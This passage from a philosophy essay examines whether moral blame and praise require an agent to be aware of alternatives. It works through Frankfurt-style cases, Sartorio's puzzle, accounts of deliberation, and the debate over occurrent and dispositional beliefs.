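If all three conditions hold, Jones is to blame for letting the sign occur, which he could have avoided, and not for the killing. If any of them fails, Ginet argues, Jones could not have knowingly avoided the murder even without Black, and calling him responsible assumes what Frankfurt was supposed to prove.

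Two of the three conditions concern what Jones knew. So Ginet, who defends the view that an alternative must exist, also requires the agent to be aware of it. Few murderers would meet his third condition, because a man driving to his victim's house normally thinks he can still turn round.

Loutensock objects to that condition with the example of a man with a drinking problem who goes to a bar, not knowing that once inside he won't be able to stop himself from drinking. He still seems to be to blame for drinking. That is plausible, but the man surely knew that going to a bar was risky for him, and this may be why we blame him. Loutensock also suggests that Black could stand ready to force Jones into the car too. If Ginet finds an earlier sign, Black could be ready to force that one, and so on back through Jones's life. This doesn't settle the dispute, since each earlier intervention needs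 its own sign and Ginet can apply his conditions to every one of them.

Fischer has a more damaging objection. He doubts that such small alternatives, which he calls "flickers of freedom," are substantial enough to explain why Jones is to blame. Had Jones not killed Smith on his own, Black would have made him do it, and it is hard to see why the possibility of being forced to kill Smith should make Jones blameworthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders answer that failing to choose on one's own is a way of doing otherwise. Others say the flicker matters because it indicates that nothing determined Jones to act as he did.

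The flicker helps even less if responsibility requires both that the option exist and that the agent believe in it. Jones believes in an alternative in which Smith lives. In the alternative he actually has, Black makes him kill Smith, and Jones doesn't believe in that one because he has never heard of Black. If Black's deadline is noon and it is now eleven, Jones can also wait an hour, and he knows it, but putting off a murder for an hour is not a permissible alternative to committing it.

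Another reply is that Jones keeps his general ability to choose differently, just as somebody stranded miles from any car still knows how to drive. Black has done nothing to him, so his ordinary skills of deciding are intact. According to Bailey, Levy draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Frankfurt's cases, that what an agent is capable of depends partly on things outside her. Both views seem right, because people use "able" in both ways. But the prisoner who knows his cell is locked also has the general ability to walk out of rooms, and most people would excuse him for staying. So general ability can't be all they mean when they accept "I couldn't leave" as an excuse.

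### How does Black know in advance?

David Widerker and Robert Kane raised a more basic problem. Black has to find out what Jones will decide before Jones decides it. Frankfurt suggests in a footnote that Jones's face might always twitch when he is about to decide one way and never when he is about to decide the other. Suppose the twitch always comes before a decision to kill, and Black sees it and does not intervene. Widerker and Kane ask whether the twitch, or whatever causes it, settles what Jones will decide.

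If the twitch settles Jones's decision, then something that happened before the decision made it inevitable. Many defenders of the principle think that nobody is responsible for a decision that earlier causes determine, so they will not agree that Jones is to blame, and Frankfurt cannot just assume that he is. If the twitch does not settle the decision, Jones could have twitched and still decided to spare Smith, and Black, reassured by the twitch, would not have stopped him. In that case Jones had an alternative, so his case is not a counterexample to the principle.

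The objection does not affect the awareness condition, because Jones believes throughout that he could spare Smith. If the twitch determines his decision, his belief is false and philosophers dispute whether he is to blame. If it does not, his belief is true and he is in the same position as John at the treadmill. He meets the condition either way, so someone who holds only that an agent must believe in an alternative need not take sides.

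Frankfurt's defenders have answered both halves of the dilemma. Fischer accepts, for the sake of argument, that the twitch settles the decision and that Jones may therefore not be responsible. But he argues that the fact that Black has closed off Jones's alternatives can't be what excuses Jones, because Black only watches, and somebody who has no effect on Jones can't affect his responsibility.

Other philosophers have tried to build cases in which nothing settles the decision in advance, yet the agent could not have chosen otherwise. In Derk Pereboom's case, Joe is considering claiming an illegal tax deduction. He will decide against it only if a strong moral reason occurs to him, and even then he might not. A neuroscientist has fitted a device that will make him cheat if such a reason occurs to him. None does, and he cheats on his own. A moral reason could have occurred to him at any moment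 before the decision, so nothing had determined that he would cheat. But he couldn't have chosen to be honest, because the reason he needed would have set off the device. To meet the awareness condition, Joe must still believe that he could file an honest return, but he needn't have in mind the moral reason that could have moved him to do so.

Alfred Mele and David Robb do without the sign. In their case, Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will cause the decision at a particular moment unless Jones makes the same decision on his own at that moment, and he does. David Hunt imagines that Jones's brain works normally while something blocks every neural pathway that would have led to a different decision. Blocking every path but one may be no different from determining the result. If so, these cases face the first half of the dilemma again.

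Stoody (2015), in *Defending Frankfurt*, challenges the principle of alternative possibilities less directly. He argues that cases in which every other path is blocked refute the idea that a person who is directly responsible is responsible *partly because* he could have done otherwise. If he is right, the principle could still be true, but there would be little reason to believe it. Frankfurt made a similar point in 2006. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, he said his example was mainly meant to bring out the difference between making an act unavoidable and bringing it about. That distinction holds even if every version of the Black story has a flaw.

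### When the belief is false

Levy, Michael Zimmerman and Ishtiyaque Haji all think that a false belief can meet the epistemic condition for blame as well as a true one can. To be blameworthy, the agent must also have acted freely.

Levy and Zimmerman's reason is that knowingly defying morality carries a special guilt, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think a person incurs even if she is wrong about what morality requires. Their argument concerns beliefs about right and wrong, but it extends naturally to beliefs about options. Suppose Ruth believes there is a safer drug in the cupboard but gives a patient the dangerous sedative because she can't be bothered to cross the room. The cupboard is empty, and the sedative was the best thing on the ward for the patient, so she did the right thing. But she thought she was risking his life to save herself a short walk,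 and it's hard to see how the cupboard's being empty could make her a better person. Lawyers have a similar puzzle about people who act without knowing the facts that would justify their actions.

Levy's other reason concerns what a person can do rationally. In a passage quoted in *Expecting Better of the Ignorantly Unreasonable* (2010), he writes that "our reasoning procedures can only operate on our actual representations", meaning how the person takes things to be. He concludes that we can't reasonably expect better of a man who sincerely believes that he may harm others for his own gain. In *Culpable Ignorance* (2016), he likewise holds that we can reasonably expect people to take an opportunity to improve what they know only when they judge that they ought to. Locke's man does not know about the lock, so it plays no part in his reasoning, and he could have reasoned his way to getting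 up and trying the door.

Taken strictly, however, Levy's argument about reasonable expectations would excuse Jones. If we can reasonably expect something of a person only when he can do it rationally, he must at least be able to do it, and Jones could not even have decided to spare Smith, because Black would have stopped him. The argument about defiance would not excuse Jones, since he defied morality as he saw it. Levy says only that *perhaps* agents do not need real access to alternatives, and some caution seems warranted.

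### A mistake about one's own powers

One might object that a mistake about what someone can do should not make him blameworthy. Imagine two men locked in neighbouring rooms, each with a child waiting at school. One has tried his door and knows it is locked. The other assumes his is open. Both go on chatting. They have the same powers, but only the second meets the awareness condition, so he seems to be to blame merely because he is misinformed.

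A more formal version of the objection starts from the maxim that "ought" implies "can". If Kristin is to blame for robbing a bank, then she ought not to have robbed it, and if she ought not to have robbed it, then she could have refrained. So nobody is to blame for what they could not avoid. Copp's (1997) *Defending the principle of alternate possibilities* relies on the same maxim, together with a fine-grained account of what people are to blame for. Widerker puts the objection as a challenge, asking what Jones should have done if he had no alternative.

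The weak point is the step from "Kristin is to blame" to "she ought not to have done it". Haji and Zimmerman reject it because they think blame depends on whether a person believes she is doing wrong. On their view, a person can be to blame for a permissible act, as Ruth is when the cupboard is empty. Someone who finds that absurd should side with Copp. It seems to me less absurd than letting Ruth off because a cupboard she never opened was empty. The misinformed man in the locked room is to blame because he thought he could fetch his child and preferred to talk, not merely because he was misinformed. The other man had no such choice to make, as far as he knew, though we may well think badly of him if he was glad the door was locked.

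The objection is stronger when applied to outcomes. Suppose a man on a pier sees a child drowning and believes he could swim out and save her, but stays put because the water is cold. Unknown to him, the current would have carried him away before he got halfway. He is to blame for deciding not to help, and for not trying. But it would be odd to blame him for the child's death, which he did not cause and could not have prevented. Jones, by contrast, did kill Smith. A false belief in an option can make a person blameworthy for what he decides, but it doesn't make him able to prevent the outcome.

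It also matters whether the agent's incapacity actually caused his action. Suppose Fred smokes next to his asthmatic son, believing that he could have resisted. If his craving made him light the cigarette, he acted under a compulsion that he didn't recognise, and his confidence in his own willpower is a poor reason to blame him. But he may have smoked simply because he felt like it, and the craving would have compelled him only if he had tried to abstain. Then he is like a drug user Frankfurt described in 1983, who takes a drug for pleasure without knowing that he is addicted and would have taken it anyway. Frankfurt thinks the addiction is irrelevant to whether the man is responsible, and the same should go for Fred's craving. In practice it may be very hard to tell whether the craving made Fred smoke. Frankfurt notes the same difficulty with a man who receives a threat meant to make him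 do what he has already decided to do.

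## Can someone who sees no alternative still deserve blame or praise?

Frankfurt's Jones never finds out about Black, so he still believes he could spare Smith. Sartorio considers an agent in the same position who knows he has no alternative. She argues that this agent can still be to blame. If she is right, the awareness-of-alternatives condition is false.

### Sartorio's puzzle

In *Perspectives on Ignorance from Moral and Social Philosophy*, Peels (2016) says that Sartorio's chapter in that collection begins with examples that favour the condition, in which people have alternatives but believe they have none. Suppose Anna is alone in a room and hears a child next door calling for help. She saw the caretaker turn the key in her door and has no way of knowing that the bolt missed, so she stays where she is. It would be unfair to blame her for not going to the child, and the obvious explanation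 is that she didn't believe she could.

Now suppose Black writes to Jones with proof of the device in Jones's brain and of what it will do if he tries to spare Smith. Jones believes him, but he has wanted Smith's money for years and the letter doesn't change his thinking. He kills Smith for the money, and the device never switches on.

Frankfurt blamed the original Jones because Black's presence did nothing to explain what Jones did. In the new version, Jones's *belief* that he has no alternative does not explain it either. If a device that plays no part in the murder does not excuse Jones, it is hard to see why knowing about the device would.

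Anna and the new Jones both believe that they have no alternative, but only Anna seems to have an excuse. According to Peels, Sartorio's solution is that blame requires a more general awareness of the moral significance of one's behaviour, not a belief in alternatives. This fits both cases. Jones knows that he is killing a man for money. Anna thinks she is just sitting behind a locked door, which would not be wrong, and does not know that she is withholding help she could give. Her false belief about the door excuses her because it keeps her from seeing the moral significance of staying.

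If the argument works, the condition does not hold in every case, but believing there is no way out can still excuse someone. Sartorio makes an exception for beliefs that interfere with deliberation, and this one usually does. If Jones had been wavering when the letter arrived, and had killed Smith because resistance now seemed pointless, he would have at least a partial excuse. Under a natural counterpart to Frankfurt's weaker principle, a person is excused if he did something only because he *believed* that he could not do otherwise, so most people who see no way out would still be excused.

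Sartorio's proposal also allows awareness of alternatives to matter in some cases, since some acts, like Ruth's, are wrong only because something better was available. Jones can see what is wrong with murder without comparing it with anything else. So the proposal and the condition conflict mainly over acts whose wrongness is obvious without considering the alternatives.

### What a defender of the condition can reply

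A defender of the awareness condition could reply that Jones decided to commit the murder before the letter came, when he still thought he could decide otherwise, and trace his blame back to that decision. Sartorio's example therefore works only if Jones reads the letter before he decides.

A better reply uses the letter against her. The original Jones didn't know he had a "flicker" of an alternative, which was to leave Black to force him. The new Jones knows this, and he can see why it matters morally, because a killing that Black's device forced on him would not be his fault. A defender can conclude that Jones knew of a way to avoid wrongdoing and did not take it.

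It is doubtful, though, that being forced to kill someone is a course of action at all, let alone a permissible one. The example also doesn't need the flicker. In David Hunt's version, every other neural pathway is blocked, and Jones might know that he could not even begin to decide against the murder. But it is hard to imagine what it would be like for someone who believed that about himself to make up his mind, and it becomes less certain that he is to blame.

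A defender might also say that Jones deserves blame, but not for the killing. People may think badly of him for being greedy and not caring whether Smith lives, as they would of the prisoner who is glad that his door is locked. This position is consistent, but Jones killed Smith on purpose and for money, and it sounds wrong to criticise him only for his attitude.

A philosopher who accepts that "ought" implies "can" may object to Sartorio's requirement. Suppose Jones accepts the maxim too. He may reason that killing Smith isn't wrong because he can't avoid it. This gives him an excuse if blame requires the belief that one is doing wrong, but not if it requires only awareness of the features that normally make an act wrong, such as the death of an innocent man. Sartorio's solution therefore works better with the second, *de re* kind of awareness.

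### Can one deliberate without believing that one's options are open?

Sartorio's example assumes that Jones can deliberate normally while knowing that the result is fixed. Many philosophers would deny this. *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* cites Dana Nelkin's remark that the free will debate has a rare point of agreement in the claim that rational deliberation presupposes a belief in freedom. Philosophers disagree, though, about exactly what the deliberator must believe.

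Peter van Inwagen holds that anyone deliberating about whether to do A or B shows that he believes he can do A and believes he can do B. As a test, he asks us to imagine deliberating about which of two doors to leave a room by, when we know that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but have no idea which is which. We could guess, or try one handle and then the other, but there seems to be nothing to deliberate about. His textbook *Metaphysics* (2009) describes a decision as a choice among forks in the road of time. On this account, Jane, who is deciding whether to confess or go on deceiving someone, has free will on this occasion only if she can take either fork.

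Determinists think that only one course of action is ever possible, yet they deliberate like everybody else. As Levy explains in *Determinist deliberations*, van Inwagen and others infer that determinists have inconsistent beliefs, because they profess determinism while their deliberation reveals a belief that it is false.

Tomis Kapitan, Nelkin and Derk Pereboom think that deliberation requires something weaker. In *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, Kapitan (1986) argues that a deliberator has to presume that his options are open as far as his own beliefs go. Nothing he believes rules out his choosing any of them, and he assumes he would carry out whichever he chose. A determinist can presume all this, since he doesn't know which choice the past has determined. Nelkin thinks a deliberator must see her own deliberation as what will make the difference between the courses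 she is considering.

Pereboom holds that to deliberate between actions, a person must not already be certain which one she will perform, and must believe that if she judged one of them best, she would normally do it as a result. The second requirement explains van Inwagen's example of a man who believes that one of two doors is locked, but doesn't know which, and so can't deliberate about which to leave by. Even if he decided that the left-hand door was best, it might be locked, so he can't count on leaving through it.

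Yishai Cohen has challenged these weaker accounts with the example of an agent who believes that manipulation will determine whatever she does. She doesn't know what she will do, and she expects to act on her own judgment, so she seems to meet Pereboom's requirements. But Cohen thinks she can't rationally deliberate. A defender of the weaker accounts can answer that her situation is strange but gives her no reason to stop deliberating, because she still has to find out what she has most reason to do and has no other way to decide.

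The new Jones is in a worse position than Cohen's agent because he is certain that he will kill Smith. He also knows that he would do so even if he judged it best not to. He fails both of Pereboom's requirements, and his options aren't open in Kapitan's sense either. So even the accounts most favorable to determinists imply that he cannot rationally deliberate about whether to kill Smith. Sartorio can answer in several ways.

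- Jones might deliberate irrationally. People often put what they know out of their minds while they make a decision, and being irrational does not excuse murder. But van Inwagen would then say that Jones's deliberation shows that he believes he can spare Smith, in which case he meets the awareness condition after all, although he also believes the opposite.
- Jones might deliberate about whether to kill Smith himself or let Black force him. He doesn't know the answer to that in advance, so the question is open. It also gives him the flicker, which helps the defender of the condition.
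- Jones might not ask whether to kill Smith at all. Karen Nielsen argues that for Aristotle deliberation is an inquiry into how to achieve one's ends, and need not begin with a set of open alternatives. Jones wants the money, sees that Smith's death would get it for him, and works out how to do it.

Sartorio's example is most convincing in the last version, in which Jones doesn't compare murder with anything else, so his belief that he can't avoid it has no comparison to interfere with. Many people do wrong this way, without asking themselves whether to do it.

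### What deliberation implies for the condition

If van Inwagen is right, anyone who deliberates believes he has more than one option. That doesn't guarantee that he meets the awareness condition, because he may think all his options are wrong. A gangster choosing between poison and a gun believes he could use either, but neither is permissible. Van Inwagen's claim also doesn't cover people who act on impulse or out of habit. Some philosophers think a deliberator is only rationally committed to believing that his options are open, meaning that he would have to accept this if he thought it through. If so, he may not actually have the belief that the condition requires.

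The weaker accounts are more useful to a defender of the condition, because they suggest how to interpret the word "open". A thief might be convinced that nobody can ever do otherwise. If the condition required him to believe in open options in van Inwagen's sense, he would be blameless for every theft he committed, as would any determinist with consistent beliefs, which is absurd. On a reading like Kapitan's or Pereboom's, the thief believes that he has an alternative if he thinks that he would leave the wallet alone if he decided to, and doesn't yet know what he will decide. He clearly meets this standard when he reaches for the wallet, so if the condition is true at all, it is true on this weaker reading.

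### Options that the agent would have refused anyway

Some people who see no alternative would not have taken one even if they had seen it. Suppose another nurse, Vera, has never heard of the safer drug and could not reasonably have been expected to know about it. She gives the sedative because she thinks it is her patient's only chance. But Vera is lazy, and even if she had known about the other drug, she would not have walked down the corridor to get it, so her patient would have died in the same way.

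Hartman (2021), in *Concomitant ignorance excuses from moral responsibility*, defines concomitant ignorance as blameless ignorance of what makes an act wrong, where the agent would freely have acted the same way without it. His main example, adapted from Thomas Aquinas, is a hunter called Bill who has been planning to murder Vic. While hunting for his dinner, Bill shoots what he has very good reason to believe is a deer, but it is Vic in a new deerskin coat. Bill is thrilled, and he would have fired even if he had known. Kevin Timpe follows Aquinas in holding that Bill is to blame for killing Vic, since his ignorance made no difference to what he did.

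Hartman argues that the leading theories of responsibility all imply the opposite. According to theories based on control, people are responsible for a consequence only if they could reasonably have been expected to foresee its morally important features. Bill couldn't have been expected to foresee that he would kill a person. According to theories based on character, people are responsible for what expresses their character. Bill's hatred of Vic didn't influence the shot, because he was hunting for dinner.

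Even if Bill had gone hunting to practise for the murder, so that his hatred helped cause the death, Hartman thinks this would be the wrong kind of influence. He borrows an example from Chandra Sripada, in which a father takes an aspirin for a headache brought on by worrying about his son. The father's love for his son helped cause him to take the aspirin, but taking it doesn't express that love.

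It also isn't enough for Bill's character to match what he did. Hartman imagines a man who intends to wipe out a town with a tornado-making machine, but a natural tornado destroys the town first. The man wanted the deaths, but he isn't to blame for them.

Many people still feel that Bill is to blame for killing Vic, and Hartman offers an explanation. The case looks much like an ordinary murder because there is a bad intention and a bad result, and the intention would have produced the result if things had been slightly different. Bill may also be to blame for his hatred and his delight at seeing the body. Hartman thinks people notice these faults and wrongly conclude that Bill is to blame for the death as well.

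The evidence about ordinary opinion partly favours Timpe. Hartman cites an experiment by Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2006) about a man called Dale, who has already decided to kill his wife's lover and is waiting for an opportunity. He is then given a drug that makes him obey orders and is told to kill the lover. Participants tended to hold Dale responsible, because he would have done it even if nobody had forced him. Hartman acknowledges that this suggests they might blame Bill as well. The result doesn't settle who is right, though, and Dale's excuse is compulsion rather than ignorance.

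One can consistently agree with Sartorio about Jones and with Hartman about Bill, even though Sartorio's argument, like Timpe's, relies on something that makes no difference. Sartorio blames Jones for the motives that actually led him to kill, whereas Timpe blames Bill partly for what he would have done in a situation that never arose.

Hartman discusses ignorance of what one is doing, and his argument needs some care when applied to ignorance of options. It clearly works for Vera. She couldn't have been expected to know about the other drug, and her laziness didn't influence her choice of the sedative, so she is not to blame for passing over the safer treatment on either a character-based or a control-based theory. The argument is harder to apply to a factory owner who pours waste into a river because he enjoys annoying the anglers downstream. He has never heard of a free collection service,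 and would not have used it if he had. On a character-based theory, he is to blame for the pollution because his spite explains what he did, whether or not he thought he had an alternative. On a control-based theory, he is excused at least for not using the service, unless he should have found out about it.

It is hard to know what someone would have done with an option she never thought of. Vera might have surprised everyone and run down the corridor. This uncertainty is a good reason not to let blame depend on what she would have done.

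### Praise for people who say they had no choice

Many people who hid Jews from the Nazis said afterwards that they had had no choice, and the political scientist Kristen Monroe heard this repeatedly when she interviewed rescuers. Few people admire them less for it. If praise required a belief in alternatives, as some think blame does, it would be hard to justify praising rescuers who believed they had none.

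But the rescuers knew that they could have shut the door. They meant that they could not have lived with themselves if they had, or that it never seemed a serious possibility. They did not believe that they had another *permissible* option, so applying the condition for blame unchanged to praise would wrongly deny them credit. A sensible version for praise would require only that the agent believe in some other option, good or bad, as the rescuers did.

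Martin Luther's case is similar. In 1521 the Diet of Worms, an assembly of the Holy Roman Empire, ordered him to take back what he had written. He asked for time to think and refused the next day, supposedly saying "Here I stand, I can do no other." Daniel Dennett uses the example to argue that responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise, and remarks that Luther was not trying to avoid responsibility. Luther knew that recanting was possible, since he had just spent a day considering it.

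Harry Frankfurt gives a fuller account of Luther's "can" in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), where he calls Luther's condition "volitional necessity". Luther had the strength and knowledge to recant, but he could not bring himself to do it. An addict may be equally unable to bring himself to stop but wish he were different, whereas Luther did not want to be able to recant. His inability came from what he cared about most, which he was unwilling to change.

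In essays from the late 1970s, John McDowell describes something close to seeing no alternative. He argues that when a virtuous person sees clearly what a situation requires, the reasons for doing wrong are silenced rather than outweighed, so they no longer count as reasons for her. A rescuer may know that hiding a family could get her killed without treating that as a reason to turn them away. She knows she could refuse, but sees nothing in favour of it.

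If believing that one has an alternative meant believing that one could bring oneself to take it, Luther would not meet the condition, but few people would think less of him for that. Robert Kane, who thinks that responsibility ultimately requires alternatives, applies tracing to praise and replies that Luther's character resulted from earlier choices in which he could have gone either way. Kane may well be right about Luther, but people don't usually look into someone's past before admiring her for a rescue.

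In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), Susan Wolf argues that blame requires the ability to do otherwise but praise does not. She imagines two equally good swimmers on different beaches, who each see a child in trouble and swim straight out. One could have stayed on the beach, but the other understood the situation too well and cared too much to do so. Wolf thinks they deserve the same praise, because responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, and both swimmers use that ability. Someone who does wrong has it only if she could have acted differently.

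Frankfurt's Jones is a problem for the half of Wolf's view about blame. In the same collection as Sartorio's chapter, Elinor Mason questions the appeal to ability altogether. According to Peels, she holds that moral ignorance exempts people such as small children from blame and praise, and that capacities matter only insofar as they affect the quality of a person's will.

Wolf's asymmetry is about what people can do. Whether there is a similar asymmetry in what they must believe depends on why we accept the awareness condition. The fairness argument supports the condition only for blame, because the argument is about whether others could reasonably have expected someone to avoid doing wrong, and people don't need a fair chance to avoid praise. Levy's view of responsibility as a choice between options, one of which is morally better, applies to praise as well.

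Someone who believes she has no alternative can still deserve praise. Suppose Black writes to Marie and Paul to tell them that if they begin to decide against sheltering a family, his device will make them shelter the family anyway. Marie takes the family in because she feels sorry for them, and hardly thinks about the letter. Paul would have turned them away, but he assumes there is no point in trying and lets them in. Marie deserves praise and Paul doesn't, although they have the same belief about their alternatives. As with blame, what matters is whether the belief explains what they did. The case against requiring awareness of alternatives is clearer for praise than for blame, since there is nothing unfair about admiring Marie.

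Some kinds of praise do require a belief in alternatives, because of what the praise is for. A nurse who stays with her patients during an epidemic, believing that the army has sealed the hospital, may deserve a great deal of credit for looking after them well, but she doesn't deserve credit for staying. A colleague who stays despite knowing about an unguarded back door does deserve credit for staying.

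## Must the options be in mind at the moment of acting?

Shasta, the driver who ignored her drooping eyelids until she fell asleep, presumably believed that she could pull over. But suppose she spent her last half hour awake going over a quarrel with her brother and never thought of stopping, although she would have said "of course" if a passenger had asked whether she could. Her belief that she could stop was then dispositional, not occurrent. Whether she meets the awareness-of-alternatives condition depends on which kind of belief the condition requires.

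Philosophers have debated this question mainly in relation to beliefs about right and wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Zimmerman, Carl Ginet and Gideon Rosen all require an occurrent belief, as Levy once did, whereas Ishtiyaque Haji, Rik Peels and Kevin Timpe think that a dispositional belief can be enough. In Haji's example, Tara believes that getting drunk is wrong but isn't thinking about that as she drinks her third gin and tonic. If the same division applies to beliefs about options, occurrentists must say that Shasta was not directly to blame for driving on, while dispositionalists can say that she was.

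### The case for conscious thought

Zimmerman's 1997 argument has four steps. A person can't intend to heed or disregard a belief that she doesn't have in mind. Without such an intention, she can't deliberately act on the belief or despite it. In that case, the belief plays no part in the reasons for which she acts. And she is to blame only if a belief that she is doing wrong plays a part in those reasons.

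The argument seems at least as strong for options. Shasta drove on without considering stopping, so she did not decide to drive on rather than stop. If choosing badly means passing over a better option, it is hard to see how she could have passed over one she wasn't considering.

Levy's argument that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they can do rationally, and not by luck, also favours the occurrentists. He writes that "we cannot deliberately guide our behavior by reasons of which we are unaware" (2009, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If Shasta had been considering whether to stop, she could have reasoned her way to the hard shoulder. Because she wasn't, the thought of stopping could have come to her only by luck.

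But nobody can choose to think of an option before thinking of it, since the choice would already involve the thought. So no option first comes to mind by choice, and it would be odd to call all of this luck. Heavy eyelids fairly reliably make most experienced drivers think of stopping. A dispositionalist can say that this is enough to make it reasonable to expect Shasta to stop, because the belief would ordinarily come to mind in her circumstances.

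### Forgetting, and refusing to think

The most familiar objection to the occurrentist position comes from forgetting. Peels (2011), in *Tracing Culpable Ignorance*, imagines babysitting a four-year-old girl whose mother has told him the girl is seriously allergic to milk. An hour later he forgets and gives her a glass of milk. Peels thinks he would clearly be to blame. He doesn't give in to temptation, and he isn't ignorant, because he still knows about the allergy.

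The babysitter forgets a fact about the milk, but not the option of pouring water, which he presumably would have chosen if he had remembered the allergy. Ruth would be forgetting an option if she heard about the safer drug on a training day in March but, with a patient convulsing in June, remembered only the sedative. Most people would judge her less harshly than the babysitter. A dispositionalist can allow for this by saying that she knew of the option but the emergency partly excuses her.

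Another objection is that if only conscious beliefs count, people could escape blame by refusing to think. A driver in a hurry could keep rest areas out of his mind by turning up the radio. An occurrentist can answer that he had the option of stopping in mind when he reached for the radio, so he is to blame for turning it up and, by tracing, for what followed. This answer works for a driver who notices the thought and pushes it away, but less well for one so used to avoiding the subject that he never has the thought clearly in mind.

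The gangster choosing between poison and a gun is a worse problem for the occurrentist. If he is blameworthy only when consciously thinking of a permissible alternative, he has an excuse whenever he is too absorbed in the details to think of sparing his victim. An occurrentist can trace his blame back to his decision to kill, but the gangster may not have thought of sparing the victim then either.

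Peels also answers Zimmerman's argument directly. A lecturer who tells his students that Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859 does so partly because he believes that students are in the room and that they can learn by listening to him. He isn't thinking about either belief, yet both are among his reasons. Zimmerman makes an exception for routine or habitual acts, but the lecturer may never have said the sentence before, and if saying it counts as habitual, so does much of what people do.

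This reply works for beliefs that support an act. If the lecturer stopped believing there were students in the room, he would stop talking. Shasta's belief that she could pull over doesn't support her driving on, and she would have driven on without it. The same is true of the babysitter's belief about the allergy. Peels shows that a belief can be one of someone's reasons without being in mind, but not that a belief about a neglected option is one of them. Sometimes an unconscious belief seems to affect what a person does. Haji imagines someone who talks herself into not paying her taxes, because she wants to fit in with her libertarian friends, while unconsciously believing she ought to pay. Shasta isn't like her, though a driver who deliberately avoids looking at the signs for rest areas may be.

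A dispositionalist would do better to reject the last step of Zimmerman's argument, at least for beliefs about options. According to the fairness argument for the awareness condition, a person's belief that she has an alternative matters because it makes it reasonable to expect her to take it. A belief she could easily have called to mind seems to be enough for that, whether or not it was among her reasons. People who accept the condition because blame must be fair therefore have some reason to prefer the dispositional reading, while those who accept it because choosing badly means passing over something better have more reason to prefer the occurrent one.

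### Levy's later view

In his 2014 book *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, Levy argued that moral responsibility requires awareness of the facts that give an act its moral significance, and he explained awareness as "personal availability". *Responsibility and Consciousness* (King and Carruthers 2022) describes two requirements that Levy sets for personally available information. The person can retrieve it effortlessly when prompted by any of many ordinary cues, not just by a leading question. It is also "online", meaning that it is helping to guide what she does.

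Levy gives the example of a woman who forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to go out with friends. While dressing, she picks out the necklace her spouse gave her on their first anniversary. Her knowledge of the date is influencing her, so it is online. But she has walked past the wedding photographs and looked at the calendar without remembering, so she can't retrieve it easily. In a variation, she is travelling somewhere remote where nothing reminds her. She would have remembered at home, but the information isn't online. On Levy's test, she lacks the necessary awareness in both cases.

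Levy's view that this kind of awareness matters is based on the global workspace theory of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work unconsciously and in parallel. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning* explains that because a person has to act in a coherent sequence, something must select the most relevant information and let the systems exchange it. Information becomes conscious when attention makes it active enough, and the systems for planning, decision-making, speech, memory and emotion can then all use it.

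Levy thinks that a person can assess an act and its likely consequences against her own values, plans and projects only if the information is shared in this way. If she can't make that assessment, she can't respond properly to the moral reasons against the act, so she lacks the control that blame requires. The act also doesn't express what she cares about, because she hasn't assessed it against her values. In *Consciousness and Morality*, Shepherd and Levy conclude that she has an excuse on the two most popular kinds of theory, those based on control and those based on quality of will. In *The importance of awareness*, Levy goes further and argues that we should identify a person's values with attitudes she is conscious of.

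Sleepwalking is an extreme example of acting without this kind of assessment. In 1987, Kenneth Parks drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's house in Canada and stabbed his mother-in-law repeatedly. A jury accepted that he had been sleepwalking and acquitted him. Shepherd and Levy attribute such behaviour to skills that people learn consciously and can later use automatically. Parks could steer a car, but he probably couldn't consider turning back. King and Carruthers agree that he wasn't responsible, but they think this is because sleep had shut down his values and his ability to make decisions, not simply because his behaviour was unconscious. Ordinary unconscious thinking doesn't shut these down.

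Levy's requirements are hard to meet for an option that a person isn't thinking about. Shasta felt her eyelids droop and drove past signs for rest areas. If she still didn't think of stopping, the reasoning in the anniversary case suggests that she couldn't easily retrieve the thought. If there had been no signs or symptoms, she would have been like the woman on her travels, whose knowledge wasn't online. Either way, she wasn't aware of the option. Her knowledge that the road had a hard shoulder may have been guiding her steering, but only to keep her away from it.

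So although Levy no longer requires an occurrent belief, he still excuses nearly the same people for missing an option. The main exception is someone who has considered an option and is still acting on her decision against it. If Shasta thought about stopping at the last services and decided to keep going, that decision may still be guiding her while she thinks about her brother, and she could easily recall the option she rejected.

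King and Carruthers deny that responsibility requires consciousness. They describe a "relevance network" in the brain, which checks sights, sounds and memories that a person isn't attending to against her values and goals, and can draw her attention to them. This is why people at a noisy party notice their own name in someone else's conversation. A woman who forgets her anniversary may do so because it didn't matter enough to her to draw her attention, and her spouse could reasonably blame her for that. *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, a review of Levy's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, similarly points out that many attitudes outside the workspace are still available to it, and would presumably enter it if the person's other attitudes required this.

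This is a good objection to Levy's view of forgotten facts, but it is less convincing when applied to options. The relevance network compares things to pay attention to, and it doesn't follow that it also compares possible actions. To compare driving on with stopping, Shasta would have to imagine where each would lead and how much she would mind the result, and that kind of task seems to require several systems to share information.

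### Which unthought options count?

The occurrentist position has the clear advantage that it is easy to say which options a person is aware of, since only a few can be in mind at once. The dispositionalist also has to decide which of the other options count. Shasta could have sung, phoned her sister or taken any exit, and in some sense she knew it. If all such knowledge counts as awareness, almost everyone is aware of countless alternatives all the time, and the condition excuses hardly anyone. Haji's and Peels's cases don't raise this problem because each is about one particular belief.

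The condition rules out many of these options. An alternative has to be something the agent would do instead of the act in question. Singing does not count, since Shasta could have sung while driving on. An alternative also has to be permissible. Most of the remaining options are ways of getting off the road, and Shasta knew that she could stop, so it hardly matters whether she had a separate belief about every lay-by.

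Some of the remaining options may be very remote. Suppose Ruth, who has never heard of the safer drug, has a card in her locker with the home number of a consultant who would have told her about it. He gave her the card two years ago, and she hasn't thought about it since. She believes, dispositionally, that she could ring him. But it would be harsh to treat her like a nurse who thought of ringing him and couldn't be bothered.

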